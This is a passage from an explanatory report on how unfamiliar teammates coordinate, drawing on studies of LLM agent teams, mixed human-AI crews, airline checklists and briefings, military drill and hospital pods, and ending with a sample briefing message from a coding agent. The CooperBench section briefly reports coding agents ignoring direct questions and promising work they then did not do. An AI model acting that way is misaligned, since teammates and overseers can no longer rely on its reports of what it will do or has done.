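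The loss also appears in realistic work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 jobs in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features usually affected overlapping code but were compatible, which the researchers had proved by writing a joint solution. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. Messaging reduced clashes between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. Agents sometimes ignored direct questions, or promised to do something and then didn't.

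A second agent can still help. In *MECoBench* (2026), a set of tasks in simulated physical environments, most models did better with a second agent on tasks that one agent could do alone, probably because the two could divide the work. In the mazes and the bomb game, a second agent added no capacity that the task needed, and splitting the information forced the pair to communicate facts that a single agent would have had from the start.

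By late 2026, stronger models lost little when their teammates behaved well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. It scored each model only on tasks the model could do alone, which largely rules out weak task skill as an explanation for failures. Every model passed most tasks with a well-behaved teammate. When the teammate was scripted to cause a problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for a bad deal, scores fell by 20 to 47 percentage points.

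Negotiation showed the contrast most clearly. When the leading models worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they found the best way to share out supplies every time, compared with 84% of the time with an ordinary teammate. They fully met the standard only 14% of the time with a teammate who used guilt and threatened to leave, but the deals they accepted still averaged 95% of the best possible joint value. The score therefore penalises giving way more heavily than the practical result justifies.

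Other failures came from not noticing what a teammate needed. In one task, a supplier announced a 9% price rise from Monday, and a colleague on leave had an £18,640 order due to go out that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. Both models could do the job when they had all the facts. In a smaller study of six models, agents that noticed such a need acted on it in 73 of 76 runs, so the main weakness was keeping track of other people's work.

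Teams sometimes do worse because they lack a rule that everyone follows. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one test, four agents had to get their users' repairs into a program before a deadline, with too little time for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for the single agent. The teams were capable of the work but had no common way of deciding whose repair should go first. Once the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, the teams reached about 97%.

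In the same study, teams did much worse when information was spread over several calls. Agents in a simulated clinic had to book urgent patients and find new times for the people they displaced. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the single agent's 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the single agent's fell only to 92.6%. The agents in each team also served separate users, so their losses include the effects of conflicts of interest as well as the difficulty of working with others.

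None of this shows how much an AI agent would gain from knowing its partner, because few experiments have the same agents work together repeatedly. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) did so, using a game in which one player describes an item for the other to identify. Human pairs needed 3.93 conversational turns per correct answer early on and averaged 2.56 over the whole session, as they developed shorthand. Pairs of agents needed 2.03 throughout. The agents gave exhaustive descriptions from the start and never learned to shorten them, so they were no faster with a familiar partner than with a new one.

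An AI agent can do much worse with an unfamiliar partner when it has to find out what that partner can do. In the recipe task in *NestRL*, partners adapted and differed in which recipes they could prepare. An LLM agent succeeded only 33% of the time overall, but its success rate rose from 16% to 46% over repeated episodes with the same partner. It did worse at first because it didn't yet know what its partner could do, which a brief introduction might have told it.

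### When an AI takes a person's seat

Human teammates can also change their behavior when an AI joins. In *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on mixed teams and found that they usually do worse than all-human teams when the work requires close coordination. Members communicate less well, trust the AI less than they would a person, and develop less of a shared mental model. The main exceptions are chess and medical diagnosis, where a person can consult an AI and then decide, so the work requires much less moment-to-moment coordination.

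The review describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which an AI replaced one human member of a team playing a video game. Coordination failures increased and performance fell, especially in teams of low or medium skill, partly because the remaining humans made less effort. An ordinary test of the AI would miss this loss, since the AI could play its own part well while its teammates contributed less. People may ease off because they expect the AI to cope, or because they can't predict it and see less point in trying. Reduced effort is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

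In another set of studies, an AI took one of the three places in a crew operating a drone. According to the review, these crews coordinated and performed worse than all-human crews, even when the humans were novices. A related experiment with the same task found that members of mixed crews volunteered less information and asked for less, which matters when each member knows different things. It's hard to say how much of this was the AI's fault. The AI may have communicated poorly, but its human teammates may also have told it less because they doubted it would understand.

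McNeese and colleagues compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency. The all-AI teams performed best and the mixed teams worst. This helps to rule out the explanation that the AI was simply bad at the task, because the all-AI teams should then have done worst. The mixed teams' poor performance must have come from combining people and agents, either because the two worked in different ways or because the people changed their behaviour. The agents in the all-AI teams may also have benefited from sharing a design, much as partners in self-play do.

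Musick and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect on people. They told some participants that they were working with an AI, although every teammate was human. In interviews, these participants said that communicating with the AI was difficult and that it held back the team's shared understanding. Since no AI was present, their belief that there was one must explain at least some of what they reported. But the interviews covered how people experienced the work and can't be used to measure how much the belief reduced their performance.

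These results may not apply directly to current LLM agents. Schmutz and colleagues published their review in June 2024, and most of the AI teammates in the studies it covered had far less command of language than today's models. The reviewers also say that many of them were closer to tools than to team members. Even then, training in coordination recovered some of the lost performance in mixed teams, particularly those that had been doing badly.

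More recent evidence is more favourable to language models as assistants. In a 2025 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and a different group of colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without a language model. People working alone with the model did about as well as pairs without it. This is compatible with the video game result, because the model had no position of its own to fill and nobody had to synchronise their actions with it. The arrangement resembles the medical cases, in which a person asks for help and can ignore it.

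Little research covers what happens when an AI agent first joins a team. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 on people working with agents. Most concerned the division of roles or the development of an existing team, and far fewer examined how such teams form. To measure how much unfamiliarity reduces performance, an experiment would need to pair the same agent with people who had and hadn't worked with it before. Telling half of each group that the agent was human would show how much of the loss came from their reaction to a machine.

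## How do shared roles and standard procedures let strangers work together?

Two pilots who have just met seem to work together nearly as well as two who know each other, most likely because both learned the same roles, checklists and phrases beforehand.

J. Richard Hackman and Robert Ginnett, who studied airline crews, described the structure that a new crew inherits as a shell. Before the pilots meet, the airline and its regulator have settled what the job is, who belongs to the crew, what each position does and who has the final say, leaving the captain to cover the rest in a briefing.

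The shell also gives airlines a lot of freedom in scheduling. Hackman told Harvard Magazine that airlines treat each employee and each aircraft as a separate unit, so a normal day's flying can involve two or three changes of aircraft and as many cabin crews. Scheduling pilots in fixed groups of two or three would cost an airline millions in lost flexibility.

### One checklist item, step by step

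Flaps and slats are movable panels on the wings that give extra lift at low speed. An airliner that tries to take off without them may be unable to climb. Airlines differ in the details, but a typical check of the flaps before takeoff goes roughly like this:

1. The captain, who is steering towards the runway, calls for the checklist by name. The first officer now knows that the captain is ready to pay attention to it, and both know which list they are on.
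2. The first officer reads out "flaps". Neither pilot has to remember what comes next or wonder whether the other has already checked it silently.
3. The captain looks at the indicator and answers with the setting it shows, such as "five". An answer like "checked" would tell the first officer only that the captain was satisfied.
4. The first officer compares the answer with the indicator and with the setting they calculated for this takeoff. This can catch a wrong setting or a misreading, and it also shows up any case where the two pilots had different figures in mind.
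5. After the last item, the first officer announces that the checklist is complete. If a radio call interrupted them halfway through, both pilots can tell that they still have items to do.

The two pilots can complete every step without either knowing whether the other is careful, forgetful or shy. Because the wording is fixed, they also know that a missing answer means something is wrong.

A checklist can't help if nobody starts it. An investigator of a 1980s airliner crash explains in a Flight Safety Foundation publication that the pilots failed to run a critical checklist, so they didn't notice that the flaps and slats were not set for takeoff. The automatic warning that should have alerted them had lost electrical power.

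### Drill among soldiers

Soldiers often have to coordinate when they can't talk freely, so armies rely even more on fixed signals. *The Word of Command* (King, 2006) describes the training of young Royal Marines officers, which King observed between December 2003 and May 2004. NATO forces give orders in the same six parts whether the audience is a general staff or a section of eight soldiers. The commander also questions particular people, and their answers show both the commander and everyone else whether they have understood.

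Under fire, a short phrase can replace a long instruction. A section divides into two teams of four. When its commander says "final position", one team knows to stay where it is and keep firing while the other assaults. One training sergeant thought three such phrases were enough to run an entire section attack.

Some drills exist to stop small errors from adding up. When about 30 officers move silently through a wood, spread over 200 yards, they pass a hand signal down the line to mark a meeting point. Each must stand exactly where the previous person stood and point at the same spot. If everyone points from a few yards further back, the last person's meeting point could be 200 yards from the first person's, and anyone who gets lost may never find the others. Errors could add up in much the same way along a chain of AI agents that each summarise a message before passing it on.

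Even a very clear signal works only if everyone agrees about the situation. During a planned attack, a burst of friendly rifle fire is the signal for the section to begin its assault drill, but on a small patrol it is the signal to withdraw. A newcomer who knows every signal but misunderstands the kind of operation could confidently do the opposite of everyone else.

King argues that military sociologists have given too much credit to friendship and too little to training. His best example is a Royal Marines group whose machine-gunners and anti-tank crews had a large brawl aboard ship just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When Iraqi forces ambushed the group a little later, the gunners and anti-tank crews relied on their drills, carried each other's ammunition and operated each other's weapons. This is one case, reported by the marines themselves, but it suggests that drill can help people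 work together even when they don't get on.

*Broadening the perspective on military cohesion* (King, 2021) answers a critic who objects that King's work covers only small infantry units and that most armed groups have not been modern state armies. King's work is weaker evidence about strangers, because the two sides had trained together and he accepts that military units hold together only when soldiers know one another personally.

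### A hospital where roles were not enough

The best quantitative evidence, from a hospital emergency department, suggests that clear roles alone do not coordinate people. In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) studied a department where nurses, junior doctors and senior doctors already had well-defined duties. Any free nurse picked up a patient's chart from a counter, did the nursing work and put the chart back for any free junior doctor, who later left it for any free senior doctor. This avoided idle time, but people often didn't know who else was treating their patient. A doctor might share six patients with six different nurses.

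The hospital then divided the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. A pod typically had three nurses, one or two junior doctors and one senior doctor. Managers assigned people to pods more or less at random for each shift, and because shifts overlapped, all the staff in a pod could change within five hours. Colleagues sometimes worked together for an hour before introducing themselves.

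| Measure | Before pods | With pods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each staff member worked with per day | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Patients per day | 251 | 321 |
| Staff per day | 75 | 81 |
| Deaths in the department | 0.11% of patients | 0.09% of patients |

Patients left about three hours sooner, a cut of nearly 40%, even though each staff member handled more patients. Most measures of care quality barely changed. Valentine and Edmondson attribute 38% of the time saved to staff having fewer colleagues to keep track of. In interviews, staff said they could now see who was working with them, and that nurses felt able to press doctors for an answer.

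The pods may not account for all of the improvement. In the same redesign, the hospital also standardised the first nursing assessment and the discharge paperwork, added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, and gave everyone at least one shift of training in a trial pod. It had been doing so badly that a national benchmarking group regarded it as an outlier, so it had unusual room to improve. There was no comparison with a similar hospital. Some staff thought that rivalry between pods, which they called the "Pod Wars", had sped up the work, though it also made nurses less willing to help in other pods.

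Still, the nurses and doctors had the same basic roles before and after. The change gave them a small group they could identify and a shared queue of patients. An agent that joins a team with the title "reviewer" may likewise need to know whose work it reviews and who will act on its comments.

### When the procedure runs out

Valentine and Edmondson cite research on firefighters, trauma units and film crews that found people in highly specified roles still had to improvise together. Roles help with this by limiting who might improvise what. A nurse who can't get a needle into a patient's vein may swap tasks with another nurse, but neither will start diagnosing the patient.

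It probably helps if some roles overlap. If every duty belongs to exactly one role, a team can't easily cover for someone who is busy or absent. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a study of emergency teams with and without a nurse practitioner, whose skills overlap with those of both nurses and doctors. In teams without one, patients stayed longer and staff handed more of them over at the change of shift, even after the researchers controlled for available labour and time of day.

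Procedures help least when nobody foresaw the situation or when members disagree about what is happening. This fits the flight simulator results, where any benefit from having flown together appeared in emergencies.

### The lever game

Two agents without a shared manual may still be able to coordinate if they reason about the task in the same way. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If you choose the same lever, you both earn the amount it pays, and otherwise you earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

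The nine better levers have no names or positions that both players can rely on, so you have no reason to choose one over another, and neither does the stranger. Suppose that each of you takes the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The expected payoff is

V(q) = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

The first term covers the case where both players choose the odd lever. The second covers the case where both choose from the other nine, which happens with probability (1 − q)² and produces a match one time in nine. If neither player ever takes the odd lever, V(0) is about 0.11. If both always take it, V(1) is 0.9. Anything in between gives less than 0.9, because V is U-shaped and must peak at one end. The odd lever would still be the best choice if its reward were only 0.12.

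Ordinary self-play never finds this answer, because two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 and have no reason to accept 0.9. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way failed completely with partners from separate training runs.

Other-Play is a change to the training that leads agents to the odd lever. Let J be the expected score of a pair of policies π¹ and π², and let φ be a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The two training goals are

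self-play: choose π to maximise J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play: choose π to maximise E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where E averages over all such relabellings, chosen at random. In practice, the two players see differently shuffled versions of the same game. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" finds that its partner's lever 3 is usually a different one. Shuffling can't disguise the odd lever, so the agents learn to use it. They earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with strangers. The method also improved scores between separately trained agents in Hanabi, where the colours of the cards are interchangeable.

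Designers who can't agree on a procedure for every task can still agree on a principle for choosing one, that an agent should not rely on a distinction its partner might draw differently. But both agents have to follow this principle, because an agent that pulls the odd lever gets no reward if its partner has learned to pull one of the others.

The principle also does not always lead to a single plan. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round game in which the players see each other's first choice before making their second. If they match in the first round, they can both repeat that choice or both switch away from it. Either plan works perfectly when both players follow it, and Other-Play gives no reason to prefer one. Most people would presumably repeat what had just worked, but that preference comes from shared habits, not the rules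 of the game.

### Agreeing without negotiating

LLM agents do share habits of this kind, because they learned from much of the same text. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) tested how well copies of one model can coordinate without discussion in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*. Two to six simulated robots had to reach different goals on a 20-by-20 grid. Each robot had its own copy of the model, which ranked the goals for it, and the copies exchanged rankings once. When several robots competed for the same goal, each copy independently named the robot that should get it.

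Suppose robot 1 is three steps from the disputed goal and five from another, while robot 2 is four steps from the disputed goal and eight from the other. Robot 1 is closer to the disputed goal, but the team needs eight steps to finish if robot 1 takes it and only five if robot 2 does.

The seven models produced 8,511 conflicts. In five models, the copies agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time.

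| Model | Agreement at first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% |

Most conflicts involved two robots, and in those, two copies guessing at random would agree half the time. Including the larger conflicts lowers that rate to roughly 40%, so the weakest model did only moderately better than chance.

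With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that always favoured the robot with the lowest number, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. But the fixed rule was easy to beat because it ignored distance. If a designer could give all the robots a rule in advance, it could be to choose the winner that lets the team finish soonest and use robot numbers only to break ties. The robots would then always agree without consulting a language model.

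The test conditions also made agreement easier. Sinishaw and colleagues gave all the copies the same distances and payoffs, told them that the others were identical, and used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. They did not test teams of different models. Above all, most conflicts had a best answer that each copy could work out for itself, much like the odd lever.

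### Is common training a shared profession?

Agents do much worse when the choice is arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob guesses which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. They haven't agreed on what the light means.

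If Bob guesses after seeing the signal, and p is the probability that he reads it as Alice intended, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5. Signalling is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light as she intends, and she has little reason to be that sure if they haven't agreed on what it means.

Leading models often signalled anyway. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither meaning was better, but still reasoned its way to using the light for "cat". As Bob, GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice. Newer and stronger models haven't reliably solved the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

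Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. It usually switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. It behaved as if a copy would share its idea of the natural signal, but it had no consistent idea of what that signal was.

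Common training data doesn't give language models shared conventions the way professional training does for pilots. Pilots practice one convention until they stop considering the alternatives. A language model's training data includes all the alternatives, so a light can mean either animal, and nothing in the training has settled which meaning to use with this partner. Training also hadn't settled which coordinate convention the two grok-3 agents in the maze should use.

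Shared culture can still help when the labels make one choice obvious. In a similar game, agents that wrote programs to play on their behalf coordinated almost perfectly because they all matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. When two cues conflicted, models differed in which one they followed. Given a choice between a lever with a slightly higher reward and one marked with a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six attempts.

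Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents something closer to a professional rule, which told them to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. The rule is more or less Other-Play written in English. With it, agents from different developers consistently removed the wall and earned the guaranteed 5 points. The rule reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option even in games where partners could have built up a convention as they played.

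Shared training also makes cross-checking less effective, as in the example of two copies reading a flight route. Suppose two checkers each miss one wrong entry in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one wrong entry in 400. But if the second checker misses half of the errors that the first one missed, one in 40 gets through, ten times as many. A team that uses one model for every role may therefore work together as quickly as people who share a profession, but without the protection of an independent check.

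### Assigned tasks, protocols and instruction files

A more practical way to give agents roles is to divide the work before they start. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare teams of agents with networks of computers that share a job. In both, several workers act at once, each sees only part of what is going on, and any can fail.

Computer scientists have long known that extra machines help only with work that can proceed in parallel. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup as

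S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/n]

where n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work that they can do at the same time. With five workers, S is about 3.6 if p is 0.9, but only 1.2 if p is 0.2. The law leaves out the cost of coordination, so real teams usually do worse.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five copies of one model a programming project with 20 parts. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own parts, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. These agents overwrote each other's files and started on parts that depended on unfinished work.

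Fixed assignments also made delays longer, because no other agent could take over a slow agent's part. The typical wait for the slowest agent was 2.64 seconds per round, compared with 1.42 when agents could choose. As in the emergency teams, some overlap between roles protects against delays.

Assigning tasks in advance requires someone who knows the whole project, and an agent that arrives halfway through needs another way to find its role. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a newcomer declares a role such as "Python Expert" and receives matching messages. Agents can join or leave without anyone redesigning the team. Li and colleagues report better results than existing methods on five benchmarks, but their system also tracks which agents are reliable, so the gain can't be credited to declared roles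 alone.

Industry standards give AI agents some shared procedures. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to find and use tools and data, and to learn what each tool does and what input it needs. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets an agent publish a description of its skills, accept a task from another agent and report whether the task is under way, finished or waiting for more information. Roughly like a radio frequency and a licence, these standards let strangers make contact and state what they can do. They don't establish whether the stated skills are real, who decides when agents disagree, or what an agent commits to when it uses a word like "done".

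AGENTS.md, a text file that tells coding agents how a particular project works, such as how to run its tests, is closer to an airline manual. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub include one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed such instructions well and tested their work more thoroughly, but did not complete significantly more tasks. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists this result as null or conflicting evidence, along with Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026).

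These studies tested whether a file helps an agent finish its own task, but a manual matters to strangers mainly because it makes them predictable to one another. Researchers could test that by giving the same file to several agents that haven't worked together and counting how often their work clashes. It is encouraging that agents obey the file, since a manual can help them coordinate only if they follow it.

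### Applying the transfer test

Roles and procedures save people from having to negotiate who does what, in what order and in what words. AI agents meet the main condition for using them, since they can read a procedure and usually follow it. Assigning tasks in advance and sharing a written rule have both been shown to help AI agents work together. However, the evidence for assigned tasks comes from copies of one model, and the evidence for a shared rule comes from small games in which the rule sometimes made agents too cautious.

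Instruction files and protocols are a *plausible but untested* way to help unfamiliar agents work together. Giving an agent a defined role among people is also plausible but untested. The agent could probably learn the checklist, but its colleagues would also need to know which duties it had taken on and respond to it as they would to a first officer.

When a choice is arbitrary, such as what a light means, AI agents can't rely on common training alone. Someone still has to make the choice and tell both agents before they start.

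## What do the first minutes of a new team decide?

Before a flight, the captain briefs the crew on things the airline's manual can't cover, such as a storm approaching their destination. An AI agent could easily write a similar briefing, so it's worth knowing how much briefings achieve and which parts matter.

### What good captains did before takeoff

People in aviation tend to credit the captain when some crews do much better than others. Ginnett (1989), in *Behavioral Characteristics of Effective Crew Leaders*, complained that they often did so without defining what the captain had done. He had tried to find out in a 1987 study by following airline crews from their first briefing to the end of a three-day trip. According to the National Academies, independent experts sorted the crews into two groups, those whose captains were outstanding at leadership and crew coordination and those whose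 captains were deficient.

Ginnett found that he could predict a crew's overall performance from how the captain behaved in the first briefing. Effective captains set a positive tone, made it easy for others to speak, stressed each person's role and treated the cabin staff as part of the crew. Clothier (1991), in *Cockpit Resource Management*, adds that briefings associated with better performance were interactive, used the word "we" and gave guidelines for how the crew should act. The less effective captains varied in their behavior, but none of them got the crew to see itself as one team.

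Including the cabin staff could matter. A flight attendant may be the first to see ice on a wing, and will probably call the cockpit sooner if the captain has asked for such calls.

The study can't show that the briefings caused the better performance. A captain who briefs well probably also listens well on the second day, and the crew might have done just as well without the briefing. The experts chose the captains for their leadership and coordination, much the same qualities that a good briefing displays. The study also compared only outstanding and deficient captains, so a briefing probably predicts less about an ordinary crew. A better test would randomly assign captains to give either their usual briefing or one with these elements added.

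Airlines' own crew ratings have a similar problem. Observers have used a standard form to rate crews on more than 10,000 real and simulated flight segments. At two airlines that the National Academies compare, a good briefing was among the most common reasons for a superior overall rating. But the briefing was also an item on the form, so the form itself accounts for some of this link.

### Seventeen minutes in a simulator

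In *Setting the tone*, Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012) looked much more closely at what new crews say to each other. They filmed 18 pairs of licensed pilots who were taking a university course in crew resource management and had never flown as part of a crew. The researchers randomly assigned one pilot in each pair to fly and the other to monitor, and analysed only the preparation before takeoff, which lasted 17 minutes on average.

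Two coders divided this time into ten-second intervals and noted which of ten kinds of remark each pilot made. Five kinds concerned the work (commands, observations, suggestions, questions and answers). The others were disagreement, laughter, anger, apologies and small talk. A flight instructor watched the whole simulated flight and rated the crew. The researchers classed 7 crews as effective and 11 as less effective.

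A computer program then searched for pairs of remarks, such as a question and an answer, that followed each other at a fairly constant interval more often than chance would produce. Next, it treated each pair as a unit and searched for longer sequences of these units. A sequence had to occur at least three times to count. The number of layers in a sequence measured its complexity.

Effective crews did not talk significantly more or less than the others in any of the ten categories. Small talk was rare, at about one remark per crew, and gave no sign of setting the better crews apart. The researchers had five predictions about the patterns:

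| Prediction about effective crews | Less effective crews | Effective crews | One-tailed p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More of their talk falls into patterns (occurrences) | 40.3 | 24.1 | 0.118 |
| They use fewer different patterns | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.056 |
| The length of their patterns varies less | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.019 |
| The complexity of their patterns varies less | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.018 |
| They have fewer patterns involving only one pilot | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

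The first two predictions failed, and the first difference was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The other three results passed the researchers' threshold of 0.02, which allows for five comparisons but is based on a lenient overall error rate of 10%. With the usual 5%, the threshold would have been 0.01 and none of the five results would have passed.

In a one-pilot pattern, the same person might ask a question and then answer it. Zijlstra and colleagues counted 75 of these in the less effective crews and 11 in the effective ones. The pilots monitoring produced 58 of the 75, although the researchers had suspected that the pilots flying were dominating the conversation. Typically, the pilot monitoring asked a question or pointed something out, got no response, and supplied the answer. The pilot flying may have been overloaded or inattentive, or the pilot monitoring may not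 have left enough time for a reply.

The greater stability of the effective crews is harder to interpret. They had about half as many different patterns, so there was less room for the patterns to vary. The ratings also overlap with what the researchers were trying to explain, because the instructor's checklist covered the preparation and included whether crew members had clearly communicated and acknowledged who was doing what. A pilot who ignored questions would have lowered the crew's rating directly, even if this did no harm later in the flight.

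Together, the pattern measures correctly classified 16 of the 18 crews. However, the researchers tested the classification on the same crews they had used to build it, and labeling every crew "less effective" would have been right for 11. The study gives a reason to check whether early questions get answers, but it doesn't establish that the first 17 minutes determine how the flight goes.

### When does more talk help?

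An older study, by Foushee and Manos (1981), seems to contradict the finding that effective crews talked no more than others. They analysed cockpit recordings from the Boeing 747 simulator experiment mentioned earlier. Crews flying from New York to London had to shut down an engine, then decide where to land in poor weather while a hydraulic system failed and a member of the cabin staff kept asking for help at bad moments.

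In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), Foushee reported that crews who talked less tended to do worse, but the kind of talk mattered more than the amount. Crews that made more observations about the state of the flight made fewer mistakes with engines, fuel and instruments. Crews that gave more commands made fewer flying errors, such as straying from their altitude. Crews whose members often acknowledged what others said made fewer errors overall. High-error crews showed more anger and embarrassment, though the errors could have caused these feelings.

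Different circumstances probably explain most of the apparent conflict. In the 747, things kept going wrong and one person might notice something nobody else had seen, so each extra observation could be useful. In the 2012 study, the pilots were preparing for takeoff with the same instruments in front of them, so additional remarks would have told them less. That study was also small, and would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in how much the two groups talked only if the difference was well over one standard deviation.

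In both studies, the better crews were more likely to respond to each other. In an incident Foushee describes, an alarm sounded in a cockpit and the flight engineer asked whether the captain wanted it off. The engineer heard no reply, assumed the answer was yes, and disabled the alarm. Because it had stopped so soon, the captain took it for a false warning, and he learned only after landing that the engineer had disabled it.

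This evidence also comes from whole flights under pressure, so it is stronger support for talking and replying throughout the work than for a good opening.

### How much can a first meeting settle?

Early habits can last for weeks. Zijlstra and colleagues cite a project team studied by the organisational researcher Connie Gersick, in which exchanges lasting less than a minute at the first meeting set a pattern for the first half of a 12-week project and held back its progress. But teams can recover. In the five-flight simulator experiment described earlier, crews with domineering captains began badly and were much better by the second day.

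In *Leading Teams When the Time is Right*, Wageman, Fisher and Hackman (2009) argue that much of a team's success depends on choices leaders make before it meets, such as its purpose, members and tasks. They see the first meeting as the time to put these choices into practice. One of their examples is PepsiCo's standard script for new teams. Members heard what each person was good at, responded to the team's purpose, discussed what they were jointly accountable for, identified the resources they needed, and revised a proposed set of working rules.

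The script did not include a debate about strategy, and Wageman and colleagues think that asking for one at the first meeting is almost always a mistake. Hackman and two colleagues had tested whether groups did better when a coach encouraged them to discuss strategy before starting. The coaching helped only when the obvious way to do the task was not the best. The researchers also found it nearly impossible to get groups to have the discussion, because members first needed some experience of the task and of each other.

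The project teams Gersick studied chose an approach as soon as they started work and kept to it until halfway to the deadline, when almost all of them made major changes. A new team therefore needs to decide at its first meeting how to begin and when to reconsider, and can leave most of the plan until it knows more. Aircrews have less freedom to wait, but more of their plan is already made when they start.

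### What to cover in an opening exchange

One airline's list of crew skills, in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Examples of CRM Behavioural Marker systems, as used in industry*, describes an effective briefing as one that sets an open tone, asks for input, outlines the plan and allocates tasks. Under the rating form that Clothier used, a briefing should also address possible problems. Combined with the research, these standards give five subjects for a briefing to cover.

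| Subject | What a captain might say | Support from human teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | "We need to land before the airport closes at eleven." | PepsiCo's script and the advice of Wageman and colleagues |
| Roles | "You're flying this leg. The cabin staff will call me if they see ice." | Ginnett's comparison of captains |
| Limits of competence | "I haven't landed here in snow." | An extension of PepsiCo's script, which covers what members are good at |
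| How to object | "If you don't like the approach, say 'go around' and I'll climb away." | Ginnett's finding about open communication |
| When to make a new plan | "If we're still circling at half past ten, we'll divert." | The rating form's attention to problems, and Gersick's finding about midpoints |

Support for the list comes from observation and professional practice. None of these studies randomly assigned some teams to cover all five parts and others to cover none. The parts could also be worth covering for different reasons. When a member states a limit, others can plan around it, while an agreed way to object makes interrupting less awkward. But a sentence in a briefing is unlikely to solve the larger problem of how junior pilots challenge a captain.

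### An agent joins a software project

Suppose that an online shop asks an LLM agent to add partial refunds to its payment system. Priya wrote most of the existing code, Tom manages releases, and another agent is reorganising the database. After reading the project's instruction file and the relevant code, the new agent posts this message to all three:

> I'm adding partial refunds, for release on Thursday. I'll change the refund code and its tests. I won't touch the database, which I believe the other agent is reorganising. I can run the tests, but I have no access to the live payment provider, so a person will need to check one real refund. I'm assuming the system stores amounts in pence. Priya, is that right? Tom, do you approve the release? If anyone replies "hold" and names a part that looks wrong, I'll stop work on it until we agree. I'll post a new plan if the refund table changes,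 or if the tests aren't passing by noon on Wednesday.

The message covers all five subjects in under 130 words. It also includes a question about whether amounts are in pounds or pence, because a program that confuses the two could refund a customer 100 times too much. The two grok-3 agents that wrote their maze coordinates in different orders needed a similar question before their first move.

Priya replies that new orders use pence but orders from before 2022 use pounds. The other agent reports that it will rename a column in the refund table on Tuesday. The new agent should now repeat back what has changed, saying that it will convert the older amounts and finish its database queries after the rename. Priya and the other agent can then catch any misunderstanding, as the first officer does by comparing the captain's answer with the flap indicator.

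Tom doesn't reply. The agent shouldn't repeat the flight engineer's mistake with the alarm and treat silence as approval. It can work on the code, which doesn't depend on him, and ask him again before it needs a decision.

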